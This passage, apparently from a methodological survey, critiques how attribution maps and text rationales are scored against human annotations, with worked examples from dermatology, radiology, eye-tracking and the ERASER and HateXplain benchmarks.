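| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 | 0.205 |
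| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 | 0.157 |
| SmoothGrad Integrated Gradients | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 | 0.130 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 | 0.127 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 | 0.109 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 | 0.108 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 | 0.067 |

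The threshold changes the ranking. LIME is fourth at 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, where it overtakes XRAI. SmoothGrad Integrated Gradients drops from second to fourth. Researchers who used only τ = 0.3 would therefore recommend a different method from those who used only τ = 0.7.

LIME rises in the ranking because its score stays the same while the others fall. Aksoy attributes this to LIME's use of image patches. But LIME normally gives each patch its own coefficient, so raising the threshold should remove some patches. A constant score suggests that the maps contained only two values, for example because the software had already applied a cut-off, keeping only the most important patches, before Aksoy varied τ.

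### What the 10 per cent and 235 points mean

Aksoy compares AUC-IoU with the IoU at each single threshold using

$$\frac{\text{AUC-IoU}-\text{IoU}(\tau)}{\text{IoU}(\tau)}\times 100\%$$

For LIME, the difference is −10 per cent at all three thresholds, which Aksoy reports as statistically significant. It comes entirely from not dividing the integral by its range. The area under a constant IoU of 0.1565 between 0.05 and 0.95 is 0.9 × 0.1565, or 0.1409, and dividing by 0.9 removes the difference. For the same reason, a map with an IoU of 1 at every threshold would have an AUC-IoU of only 0.9.

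The missing division lowers every method's AUC-IoU by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking on it, but it distorts every comparison with a single threshold. For example, compared with Grad-CAM's IoU at a threshold of 0.5, its AUC-IoU is 9.5 per cent lower, but its average IoU is 0.6 per cent higher.

The largest threshold effect the paper reports is a "235 percentage point" swing for plain Integrated Gradients. The method's AUC-IoU of 0.0606 is 32.9 per cent below its IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 202.7 per cent above its IoU at 0.7, and Aksoy adds the two percentages. The second percentage is large because the IoU at 0.7 is only 0.0200. Between the two thresholds, the IoU falls by 0.07, about half as much as XRAI's.

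LIME's move from fourth to first supports the paper's argument that the threshold matters, although plain Integrated Gradients is last at all three thresholds. According to the paper's abstract, the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but this figure is much weaker evidence because it doesn't measure a change in rank.

### Small and large lesions

Aksoy also divided the lesions into three groups by the number of pixels in the mask. These are the mean AUC-IoU scores:

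| Method | Small, 133 images | Medium, 160 images | Large, 207 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| SmoothGrad Integrated Gradients | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

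Grad-CAM ranks sixth on small lesions and third on large ones. Aksoy describes it as the method most sensitive to size because its score increases by 269 per cent, compared with 139 per cent for XRAI. But XRAI's score increases more in absolute terms, by 0.148 compared with 0.125 for Grad-CAM.

IoU would increase somewhat with lesion size even if the maps were uninformative. If a method highlights a tenth of the image at random, its expected IoU is about 0.03 for a lesion that covers 5 per cent of the image and 0.08 for one that covers 30 per cent. Blur Integrated Gradients, which computes its attributions while gradually sharpening a blurred image, has almost the same score in all three groups, possibly because its highlighted regions are compact, which limits their IoU with large masks.

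According to Aksoy, XRAI substantially outperforms every alternative on small lesions. Its score is more than twice Grad-CAM's but only 0.010 higher than that of Blur Integrated Gradients. Scores vary far more than that between images, with standard deviations of 0.091 for XRAI and 0.036 for Blur Integrated Gradients.

Grad-CAM may also have been at a disadvantage, because Aksoy computed its maps from a layer that was trained on ordinary photographs and kept fixed while later layers were trained to recognise melanoma. The results therefore don't show how well Grad-CAM would do on a network whose layers were all trained on skin images.

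### Why the average still depends on scaling

Averaging removes the need to choose one threshold but, as with maps A and B, the result still depends on the scaling of the map's values. Let $J(s)$ be the IoU at threshold $s$, and replace every value $a$ in the map with $f(a)$, where $f$ is a smooth, increasing function that leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The new map highlights at threshold $f(s)$ exactly what the old one highlighted at $s$. Its average IoU over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is therefore

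$$\int_0^1 J(s)\,f'(s)\,ds$$

This is an average of the old scores, weighted by the slope of $f$. Squaring the values gives more weight to scores at high thresholds, and taking square roots gives more weight to scores at low thresholds. The order of the pixels is the same in every case.

Taking square roots would also put XRAI back ahead of LIME at τ = 0.7. The square root of a pixel's value exceeds 0.7 when the value itself exceeds 0.49, so XRAI's IoU at 0.7 would become roughly its current IoU at 0.5, which is 0.233. If LIME's map contains only 0 and 1, its score would stay at 0.157. Neither method would have become better or worse at ranking pixels.

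Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because it makes only the maps' minimum and maximum values the same. It can also strongly affect the ranking. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, rescaling raised the IoU of the predictions with low values from 0.380 to 0.792 at a threshold of 0.5, moving them from last place to first. Nunnari and colleagues note that it also exaggerates weak responses and suggest rescaling with the mean and variance of the whole test set instead.

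Average precision does not have this dependence because it uses only precision and recall, not the values of τ. Changing the scale changes the threshold at which each pixel enters the highlighted region but not the order in which pixels enter, so precision and recall go through the same sequence of values. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* gives an equivalent example from object detection, where two sets of detections have the same average precision because their confidence values differ but their order does not.

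However, average precision ignores contrast, which affects what a person sees in a heatmap. Suppose a map has a value of 1 throughout the lesion, 0.9 on nearly all the surrounding skin and 0 in one corner. Its average precision is a perfect 1, but a doctor would see almost the whole image highlighted. The average IoU would be low, because the highlighted region covers nearly the whole image at any threshold below 0.9.

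Average precision also puts maps with only two values at a disadvantage. If the highlighted region of such a map has precision $P$ and recall $R$, the next threshold adds all the remaining pixels at once, and precision falls to *g*. The average precision is then $PR+g(1-R)$. A graded map that highlighted the same region first could score higher by ranking the remaining pixels well.

### Baselines and the meaning of a lesion outline

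*Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) tests methods for outlining lesions and uses annotated validation images to choose a threshold for each competing map-based method. One of its baselines, an average lesion mask that is the same for every image, had a mean IoU of 0.495 on 1,000 HAM10000 images. Aksoy's highest score on HAM10000 at any of three thresholds was much lower, at 0.278, though the two studies used different selections of images.

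In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) got much higher scores by processing the attribution maps further. They averaged the maps from Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, kept the top 40 per cent of pixels, and removed the image's outer margin and an area where rulers often appear. They then kept the largest connected region and enlarged it slightly. On 2,332 images, the final regions had a mean IoU of 0.42. Some of that score probably comes from the clean-up, because removing the margin helps whenever the lesion is near the centre.

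The researchers also applied Otsu's method, which separates dark pixels from light ones, to the greyscale photographs without using a network or an attribution map. This gave an IoU of 0.55. They warn that the method assumes the lesion is the darkest part of the image, an assumption that is less reliable on dark skin. Its IoU was also below 0.1 on 6.8 per cent of images, against 4.1 per cent for the processed maps.

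Neither baseline explains a diagnosis. As with the outlined hearts in chest X-rays, a faithful map could leave out much of the lesion if the network relied on, say, its irregular edge.

Attia and Mukherjee also found greater overlap in a network that relied more on the background. They compared an ordinary network with one they had trained on images with artificial skin around the lesion. On unaltered images, the ordinary network's Grad-CAM++ maps had a mass share of 0.55 inside the lesion outline, and the other network's had 0.44. They then placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of six skin tones. The ordinary network changed its answer in 19.8 per cent of these tests and the other network in 5.4 per cent. The second network had an advantage because it had trained on similar backgrounds. Even so, a hospital that chose between the two by mass share would have picked the one whose diagnoses depended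 more on the colour of the surrounding skin.

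## Bone tumours and other small targets

Tumours on bone X-rays usually fill much less of the image than skin lesions do, so the size of the highlighted region affects the score even more. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues, 2026) compared the maps of three networks with expert outlines on 384 radiographs that showed a tumour. For two of the networks, the mean IoU was about 0.09, even though the same maps overlapped the tumour in 78 to 87 per cent of cases.

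### Two cut-offs on one map

The researchers explained the score for "tumour" with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM, using the last layer of each network that still has a spatial grid. They enlarged each map to 512 × 512 pixels, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and applied two rules:

- For IoU, they highlighted the top 15 per cent of pixels and compared this region with the expert mask.
- For the "lesion-overlap rate", they counted a hit if at least one pixel inside the tumour had a value of 0.5 or more.

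The first rule always highlights about 39,300 pixels. A tumour covering 1 per cent of the image has about 2,600, so the IoU is only 0.067 even if the highlighted region contains the whole tumour. A random selection would score about 0.009. The second rule requires only one of the tumour's pixels.

The researchers called a tumour small if it covered at most 0.31 per cent of the radiograph and medium if it covered up to 2.08 per cent. These two groups made up 262 of the 384 cases. With 15 per cent of the image highlighted, the IoU cannot exceed 0.02 for a small tumour or 0.14 for a medium one. Even if every tumour in the two groups had the largest size for its group and the map covered it completely, their mean IoU would be 0.085. The low average is therefore compatible with maps that highlight most of the tumours. A separate network that was trained on tumour outlines and could vary the size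 of its region had a mean IoU of 0.46 on small tumours and 0.61 on large ones.

The overlap rate has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much of the image is highlighted. A map with values above 0.5 nearly everywhere would hit nearly every tumour. The rule is also more lenient than the pointing game. The highest point of a rescaled map has a value of 1, so any pointing-game hit also counts here. Jones Ortega and colleagues don't report how much of each image exceeded 0.5 or how often a random map would score a hit, so it is hard to tell how good 78 to 87 per cent is.

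### The best classifier had the lowest overlap

The table gives each network's accuracy when it used only the image, and the range of scores across the three explanation methods.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Lesion-overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.833 | 0.091–0.095 | 78–87% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.833 | 0.089–0.092 | 79–81% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.877 | 0.064–0.071 | 23–24% |

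ConvNeXt-Tiny was the best classifier but had the lowest overlap, and Jones Ortega and colleagues conclude that better classification did not go with closer overlap. They do not conclude that the other two networks give more faithful or clinically reliable explanations, and they note that they did not test faithfulness by changing the images. Yet they chose EfficientNet-B3 over ConvNeXt-Tiny to pair with the segmentation network partly because its overlap rate was higher, which gives the rate more weight than is justified by their own caveats.

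The gap between the networks also depends on the measure. ConvNeXt-Tiny's IoU is about a quarter lower than the other networks', but its overlap rate is about 70 per cent lower. As with maps A and B, the spread of the values affects how many pixels pass a cut at 0.5, but not how many pass a fixed percentile. If ConvNeXt-Tiny's maps have one sharp peak and much lower values elsewhere, few pixels will reach 0.5, even if the tumour ranks high. This could explain part of the gap, and measuring the area above 0.5 would test it.

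Two of EfficientNet-B3's errors show that overlap with the expert annotations reveals little about a single prediction. In the false alarm with the highest score, all three maps highlighted part of a foot where the experts had marked no tumour. For the missed tumour with the lowest score, the maps still covered part of it.

### A mean IoU of 0.72 on lung scans

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report far higher agreement. On 912 CT images, their Grad-CAM maps had a mean IoU of 0.72 ± 0.08 with radiologists' outlines, and each map's highest point fell inside the lesion in 91 per cent of cases.

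They do not report the threshold, the layer the maps came from or the sizes of the lesions, so their 0.72 can't be compared with the 0.09 for bone tumours. With the top 15 per cent of the image highlighted, for example, an IoU of 0.72 is possible only if the lesion covers at least 10.8 per cent of the image.

It is also unclear which network the maps explain. The introduction names CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention, but the methods section refers to the best model from the previous stage, a simpler network that combined its learned features with 48 separate measurements of texture, shape and brightness. Grad-CAM can't show the influence of those measurements. Jones Ortega and colleagues avoided a similar problem. One version of their classifiers also used the patient's age and sex, so they explained the version that used only the image.

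The average probably covers only the images with cancer. The test set also had 912 images, 456 of them without cancer. If the scores come from those images, half had no lesion to outline. Counting that half as 0 would limit the mean to 0.5. Counting it as 1 would mean that the cancer images averaged only 0.44, but the scores would then vary by much more than 0.08.

The missing lesion sizes matter because the network received images of only 128 × 128 pixels. If a scan is 350 millimetres wide, each pixel covers about 2.7 millimetres and a 10-millimetre nodule is about 4 pixels wide. A region that extends 1 pixel too far on every side would have an IoU of 16/36, or 0.44. A mean IoU of 0.72 would therefore be remarkable for small nodules but much less so for large masses.

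### Precision and recall next to IoU

Some studies report precision and recall alongside IoU, which shows whether the highlighted region is too large, too small or in the wrong place. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the tumour covers 100 of them:

| Highlighted region | Precision | Recall | IoU | Any overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel, inside the tumour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| The whole image | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | yes |
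| 1,500 pixels, including the whole tumour | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | yes |
| 1,500 pixels, touching the tumour at 1 pixel | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | yes |
| 100 pixels, 70 of them in the tumour | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | yes |

Highlighting a single pixel can give perfect precision, and highlighting everything always gives perfect recall. IoU penalises both but gives them the same score. The any-overlap rule accepts all five regions. Recall divided by precision gives the highlighted area relative to the mask's area, which is 0.01 in the first row and 100 in the second.

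Both kinds of inflation occur in Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of networks that detect drowning from CT scans of dead bodies. Four radiological technologists each marked signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways, on 150 images. The researchers compared these markings with maps from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients. They scored each map twice, once with its full extent and once after a cut with Otsu's method. The medians were:

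| Network | Cut | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | full map | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | full map | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | full map | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet | Otsu | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | Otsu | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Otsu | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The full map of Inception-ResNet-V2 and AlexNet's map after Otsu thresholding have nearly the same IoU scores, 0.14 and 0.19, but their errors differ. The Inception-ResNet-V2 map covers everything the annotators marked, but 86 per cent of it lies outside the marked area. The AlexNet map lies mostly inside the marked area but misses four fifths of it.

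Zeng and colleagues point out that the full maps had about three to four times the area of the annotations, which they say limits the IoU to around 0.35. That can't be the limit for every network, since AlexNet reached 0.48. Dividing recall by precision suggests that AlexNet's region was about the same size as the annotations and Inception-ResNet-V2's was about seven times as large. The limit for Inception-ResNet-V2 would then be 0.14, which is what it scored.

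The researchers were surprised that the better classifiers agreed less with the annotators, and suggest that the larger networks may have overfitted. AUROC was 0.94 for AlexNet, 0.97 for VGG16 and 0.98 for Inception-ResNet-V2, so the pattern holds for the full maps. But after Otsu thresholding, AlexNet drops from first to second in IoU, behind VGG16. The network with the broadest maps also has the lowest IoU on the full maps, so the ranking may reflect the breadth of the maps as much as what the networks learned.

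The choice of annotator also affects precision more than recall. One technologist marked smaller areas than the others. Against those markings, the precision of AlexNet's full map was 0.55, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for the other three, while its recall barely changed.

Recall and precision also make high scores easier to interpret. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), a paper on brain tumours, highlights everything above 40 per cent of the map's maximum and reports a mean IoU of 0.70, with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.75. The highlighted region therefore contains nearly all of the tumour and some surrounding tissue. A caption gives the IoU as the mean of 400 slices, but all three means exactly match the averages of the four example slices in the paper's table, so the result may rest on only those four.

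Precision can also help test an explanation for a low IoU. *Syncretic Grad-CAM Integrated ViT-CNN Hybrids with Inherent Explainability* (2026) highlights the top tenth of each thyroid scan's map and reports both precision and IoU. It suggests that IoU may be low because the network responds to cancer invading the surrounding tissue rather than to the nodule's size. If so, precision should also be low, because much of the highlighted region should lie outside the nodule. High precision with a low IoU would instead mean that the highlighted region covers only part of the nodule.

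### Precision alone

Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023), in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, use precision without recall. Their network is designed to detect necrosis, or dead tissue, in microscope slides of rat liver. It cuts each slide into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, scores each tile separately and gives the slide the score of its highest-scoring tile. They trained it only on whole-slide diagnoses, without labels for where the necrosis was.

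The researchers ranked the pixels of each tile and highlighted a fixed share of them. They considered IoU unsuitable for comparing the highlighted regions with pathologists' annotations because the threshold fixes the size of the highlighted region but not that of the annotated one. They used IoU to compare the maps of overlapping tiles, where the same rule had produced both regions.

Mean precision stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 at every threshold. Bertolini and colleagues take this as support for their observation that the maps often followed the border between healthy and dead tissue. A band along the border would lie about half inside the annotation, giving a precision of about 0.5.

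This explanation is plausible, but a random map's precision would also stay constant, at the annotated share of the tile. A map that ranked necrotic pixels highest would normally become more precise as the threshold rose. To rule out chance, a reader would need to know how much of the average tile the pathologists had marked. A precision of 0.45 would be far above chance if they had marked 10 per cent of it, but no better than chance at 45 per cent.

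Bertolini and colleagues also found that the highlighted region touched the annotation in more than 90 per cent of tiles, even when they kept only the top 5 per cent of pixels. They call this strong evidence that the overlap isn't just a result of highlighting many pixels. But 5 per cent of a tile is about 13,100 pixels. If that many pixels were scattered at random, they would almost certainly touch any annotation of more than a few hundred pixels. Real maps are less scattered, so overlap by chance would be less likely, but the any-overlap rule is still easy to satisfy.

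### Coverage of the object in place of IoU

Recall alone can be the right measure when a region is supposed to include some surroundings. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) study models that answer questions about photographs and documents by zooming in on parts of them. A second, smaller model takes the question, the cropped images and the answer, and estimates whether the answer is reliable. To train it, they had to label each set of crops by whether it showed the relevant object.

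A crop's score is its recall, which is the area it shares with the object's box divided by the area of the box. If there are several objects, the score is the average recall of the best crop for each. The object counts as found if the average is at least 0.75.

Filtering by IoU would have rejected nearly all the crops. Only 3.4 per cent of the training examples had an IoU of at least 0.25, and only 0.6 per cent reached 0.5. If a crop covers 5 per cent of a photograph and contains an entire object that covers 0.2 per cent of the photograph, its IoU is 0.04, even though the crop may be what someone needs to read a distant sign.

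A crop of the whole photograph would pass this test every time, so Rodriguez and Rohrbach also measured the crops on V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about details in high-resolution photographs. The median final crop covered 4.7 per cent of the image for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 2.7 per cent for Pixel-Reasoner, a smaller open model. None of these crops covered more than 25 per cent, so huge crops did not inflate the results on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, some crops covered more than half of the image.

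The object was sufficiently visible in 85 per cent of o3's answers but only 37 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's. However, o3's final crops were typically larger, and it made an average of 3.0 crops per answer, compared with 1.1 for Pixel-Reasoner. Because the score uses the best crop for each object, o3 had more chances to include it.

A crop shows which part of the image the model enlarged, while an attribution map shows how much each pixel influenced the answer. Pixel-Reasoner often answered correctly even when its crop missed the object, perhaps because it also received the whole image.

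### When the human map is continuous too

Eye-tracking produces another kind of reference. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* (Duong, Johny and colleagues, 2024), 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians looked at photographs of children's faces for seven seconds each and judged whether each child had a genetic condition. The eye-tracker recorded where they looked and for how long, so the human map has graded values, like the model's, and the researchers had to binarise both.

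They averaged the gaze maps of the clinicians who had judged the photograph correctly, after subtracting the pattern common to all photographs, because people nearly always look at the eyes, nose and mouth. A low threshold left about 7 per cent of the face highlighted, and a high one about 3.5 per cent. The network's occlusion map for the true condition had positive values over a much larger area, so they raised its threshold until it highlighted about as many pixels as the gaze map. This is size matching again, but the researchers' choice of threshold for the gaze map now sets the size, rather than an expert's outline.

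Across nine photographs of children with a condition, the mean IoU between clinicians and network was 0.15 at the low threshold and 0.10 at the high one. For regions of equal area, these scores mean the network's region covered roughly 26 and 18 per cent of the clinicians' region. A random selection would cover about 7 and 3.5 per cent. The overlap was small but above chance, and it exceeded chance by a larger factor at the high threshold, despite the lower IoU.

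Region size also complicates the comparison between people. The gaze regions of clinicians and non-clinicians who had judged correctly had an IoU of 0.47 at the low threshold and 0.34 at the high one. Duong and colleagues did not match the regions' areas here, because non-clinicians might really look around more. They conclude that the two groups differ more in where they look most intently. But smaller regions tend to have a lower IoU even when the same gaze patterns produce them, so part of the drop may come from the threshold.

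To avoid losing the graded values, the researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It rescales each map so that its values add up to 1 and compares the resulting distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The researchers averaged the divergence in both directions. It is 0 for identical maps, and at the low threshold it was 11.15 between clinicians and the network and 2.73 between clinicians and non-clinicians. The threshold still affects the divergence, because the researchers had already set all values below the threshold to zero. The formula gives infinity wherever $Q_i$ is zero and $P_i$ is not, so a finite result depends on the small number that replaces the zeros.

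Gaze also records an expert's evidence less directly than an outline does. Duong and colleagues note that an expert may recognise the decisive feature immediately and spend the remaining seconds checking the rest of the face. The gaze map would then give that feature a low value, and a network map that highlighted it could score badly even though it matched the expert's actual reason.

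## Text and the selection of the most important words

Gaze shows only indirectly which part of a face persuaded a clinician, but with text, annotators can directly mark the words that support a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with such markings. They include film reviews, articles on clinical trials, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CoS-E), and pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither (e-SNLI). The marked words, called a rationale, correspond to the expert mask, although many of the annotators were crowd workers rather than specialists.

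### IOU F1, token F1 and average precision

For models that select words outright, DeYoung and colleagues adapted the scoring of object detection, in which a predicted box either finds an object or misses it. Their IOU F1 works as follows:

1. Divide the model's selection and the human marking into spans, which are unbroken runs of words.
2. For each selected span, count the words it shares with a human span and divide by the number of words in either.
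3. Count a match if this IoU is more than 0.5 for any human span.
4. Compute precision as the share of selected spans that match, and recall as the share of human spans that have a match.
5. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Token F1 applies the F1 formula to individual tokens (the units a model reads, usually words or parts of words) instead of spans, so for one text it equals the Dice coefficient. For graded scores, ERASER uses average precision, which depends only on how the scores rank the words.

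Suppose a model gives these scores to a sentence from a positive review:

| Despite | its | slow | start | this | is | a | truly | wonderful | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The annotator marked "truly wonderful film". The model's top three words are "wonderful", "truly" and "slow", which form two spans. "Truly wonderful" has an IoU of 2/3 with the annotator's span and counts as a match, while "slow" doesn't. Span precision is 1/2 and span recall is 1, so IOU F1 is 0.67. Two of the three selected words are among the three marked words, so token F1 is also 0.67. Average precision is 0.92.

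If the scores of "slow" and "a" are swapped, the model selects "a truly wonderful". This selection shares two words with the human span, and their union contains four, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. The match becomes a miss, and IOU F1 falls to 0. Token F1 and average precision don't change, and most readers would probably consider the new selection better.

### Scattered words and whole sentences

The two F1 scores can differ just as much on real data. One model in ERASER uses one network to select words and another to classify the text from those words alone. On film reviews, a version trained without the human markings had an IOU F1 of 0.012 and a token F1 of 0.322. A version trained on the markings had a higher IOU F1 (0.124) but a lower token F1 (0.285).

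Scattered selections would explain the first result. If a model picks every other word of a 13-word phrase, its token precision is 1 and its recall is 7/13, for a token F1 of 0.70. But each selected span is a single word, with an IoU of 1/13, so IOU F1 is 0.

Selecting whole sentences causes the opposite problem. Sentences in the film reviews average 21 words, and a marked phrase of ten words can't have an IoU above 0.5 with a sentence of that length. ERASER's BERT-to-BERT model, which can only select whole sentences, had an IOU F1 of 0.075 on the reviews. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where annotators marked sentences, the same design had an IOU F1 of 0.835 and a token F1 of 0.812.

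ERASER also gives a human reference score for film reviews, where individual annotators had a mean token F1 of 0.80 against the majority vote. This overstates how well two people agree, because each annotator's marks counted towards the vote. Each review had two annotators, and their recall of 0.99 suggests that the "majority" was the words both had marked.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, applied ERASER's metrics to 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind the first two labels. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and posts averaged 23.4 words, so the researchers took a model's five highest-scoring words as its rationale. These are four of their ten results:

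| Model and source of the scores | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, LIME | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 |
| BERT, attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BiRNN trained on the highlights, attention | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT trained on the highlights, attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |

BERT, an early transformer, scores higher than the older CNN-GRU network on token F1 and average precision but lower on IOU F1, so the ranking of the two models depends on which metric is used. Training on the highlights raised all three scores for BiRNN, another older design, but lowered them for BERT's attention.

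### Random scores and attention

Average precision needs a baseline because its chance level varies widely between datasets. When DeYoung and colleagues gave words random scores, average precision was 0.014 on the clinical-trial articles and 0.594 on CoS-E. Annotators had marked about 1.3 per cent of the words in the articles, which explains the first figure. They had marked 27 per cent of the words in CoS-E, but with that share, random scores should give only about 0.33 on texts of 28 words. Perhaps the scoring covered the question without the answer options, which would raise the marked share.

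On CoS-E, the attention weights, which the model used to combine information from different words, had an average precision of 0.606, barely better than random. Gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544) were worse than random. Attention had a lower average precision on the clinical-trial articles (0.506), but this was much further above random.

DeYoung and colleagues compared these scores with a test of faithfulness called comprehensiveness. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and $r$ is the set of highest-scoring words, then

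$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

A large drop after removing the words means that the prediction depended on them. Attention had the highest average precision of the three methods on five of the seven datasets, but gradients and LIME both had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. The film reviews show the pattern:

| Source of the scores | Average precision | Comprehensiveness |
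|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Choosing an explanation method by its agreement with the annotators would favor attention, even though LIME is the better choice for finding the words that moved the prediction. Removing words also has a weakness, because it leaves broken text of a kind the model never saw in training.

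### An average number of words

Computing comprehensiveness requires choosing how many words to remove. ERASER sets this number, *k*, to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The comprehensiveness figures above instead average the results of removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. DeYoung and colleagues needed no *k* to measure agreement with humans, because average precision uses the whole ranking.

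Later researchers carried the average-length rule over to plausibility. The rule makes the selection the right size on average but not in each text. Suppose four texts have 1, 2, 5 and 12 marked words, an average of 5, and a method ranks every marked word above every unmarked one:

| Marked words | Shared words at *k* = 5 | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
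| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The ranking is perfect, so average precision is 1, but the mean IoU is 0.50 because the rule selects too many words for the short rationales and too few for the long one.

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, found that human rationales in e-SNLI covered 19 per cent of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The researchers applied the average-length rule to four sizes of the DeBERTa language model, from 22 to 304 million parameters. Accuracy rose with size, but mean IoU on e-SNLI fell from 0.28 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the largest, and on CoS-E it stayed at about 0.23.

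Heyen and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations are partly misaligned with what the models do internally. The evidence for this is weak, because each mean comes from 100 texts and has a standard error of 0.012 to 0.017, and the fixed length keeps every score well below 1. The larger models may also rely on words that people don't mark, in which case a faithful explanation would match the human rationale no better.

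The average also depends on the instructions given to annotators. The film-review annotators originally marked some of the evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues later paid for exhaustive marking. Annotators marked 7 per cent of the text in the validation reviews under the first procedure and 19 per cent under the second. For a review of average length, *k* would rise from about 58 words to about 148.

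### Fifteen words from short sentences

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) keeps the 3 most important words for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 15 for CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) and 9 for HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues had kept 5 for HateXplain. Both HateXplain numbers are supposed to be the average length of a human rationale.

The rule doesn't work on CoLA, because the procedure selects every word of a sentence that has fewer than 15. Mihaila compared twelve existing explanation methods, and their recall on CoLA ranged from 0.88 to 1, with a precision of about 0.2. Five methods had a recall of exactly 1 and a precision of 0.21 to 0.22, so the annotators can't have marked more than about 22 per cent of the words. At that rate, a sentence would have to be about 70 words long for its rationale to contain 15 words.

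This probably happened because *k* came from the training sentences, which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had annotated, while people annotated the test sentences. The twelve methods have token F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.36. Selecting every word gives 2 × 0.216/1.216, or 0.36, so one can learn almost nothing from these scores about which words each method ranked highest.

Mihaila's method, ExpNet, learns from human and machine-made rationales on two datasets to predict the important words on the third. It scored 0.468 on CoLA, 31 per cent above the best existing method. But ExpNet applies a threshold of 0.5 to its output, so it could select fewer words from each sentence. The rule required the other methods to select nearly every word. On AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

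The paper also lists a random baseline with a token F1 of 0.387 on CoLA, higher than all twelve methods. This score is not plausible if the baseline was tested on the same words. Random picks have a precision close to the share of words marked in the annotations, which is at most 0.22, so their F1 can't be much above 0.36 however many words they include. The listed precision is 0.388, and Mihaila may have scored the random baseline against different annotations.

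### Varying *k* and setting it for each text

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) varied *k* on e-SNLI, where people highlighted 4 ± 3 words. It compared six methods with each other and with three annotators per text. Agreement with the annotators generally rose with *k*. LIME and a version of SHAP matched the annotators better at small values of *k*, while the gradient-based methods needed a larger *k* to reach similar agreement.

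Part of the rise is automatic, because any two selections are identical once they include the whole sentence. The agreement measure averages, over all words that at least one method selected, the share of methods that selected each word. With two methods, a shared word counts 1 and an unshared word counts ½, so the measure equals (1 + IoU)/2 and is at least 0.5 even when the selections share no words.

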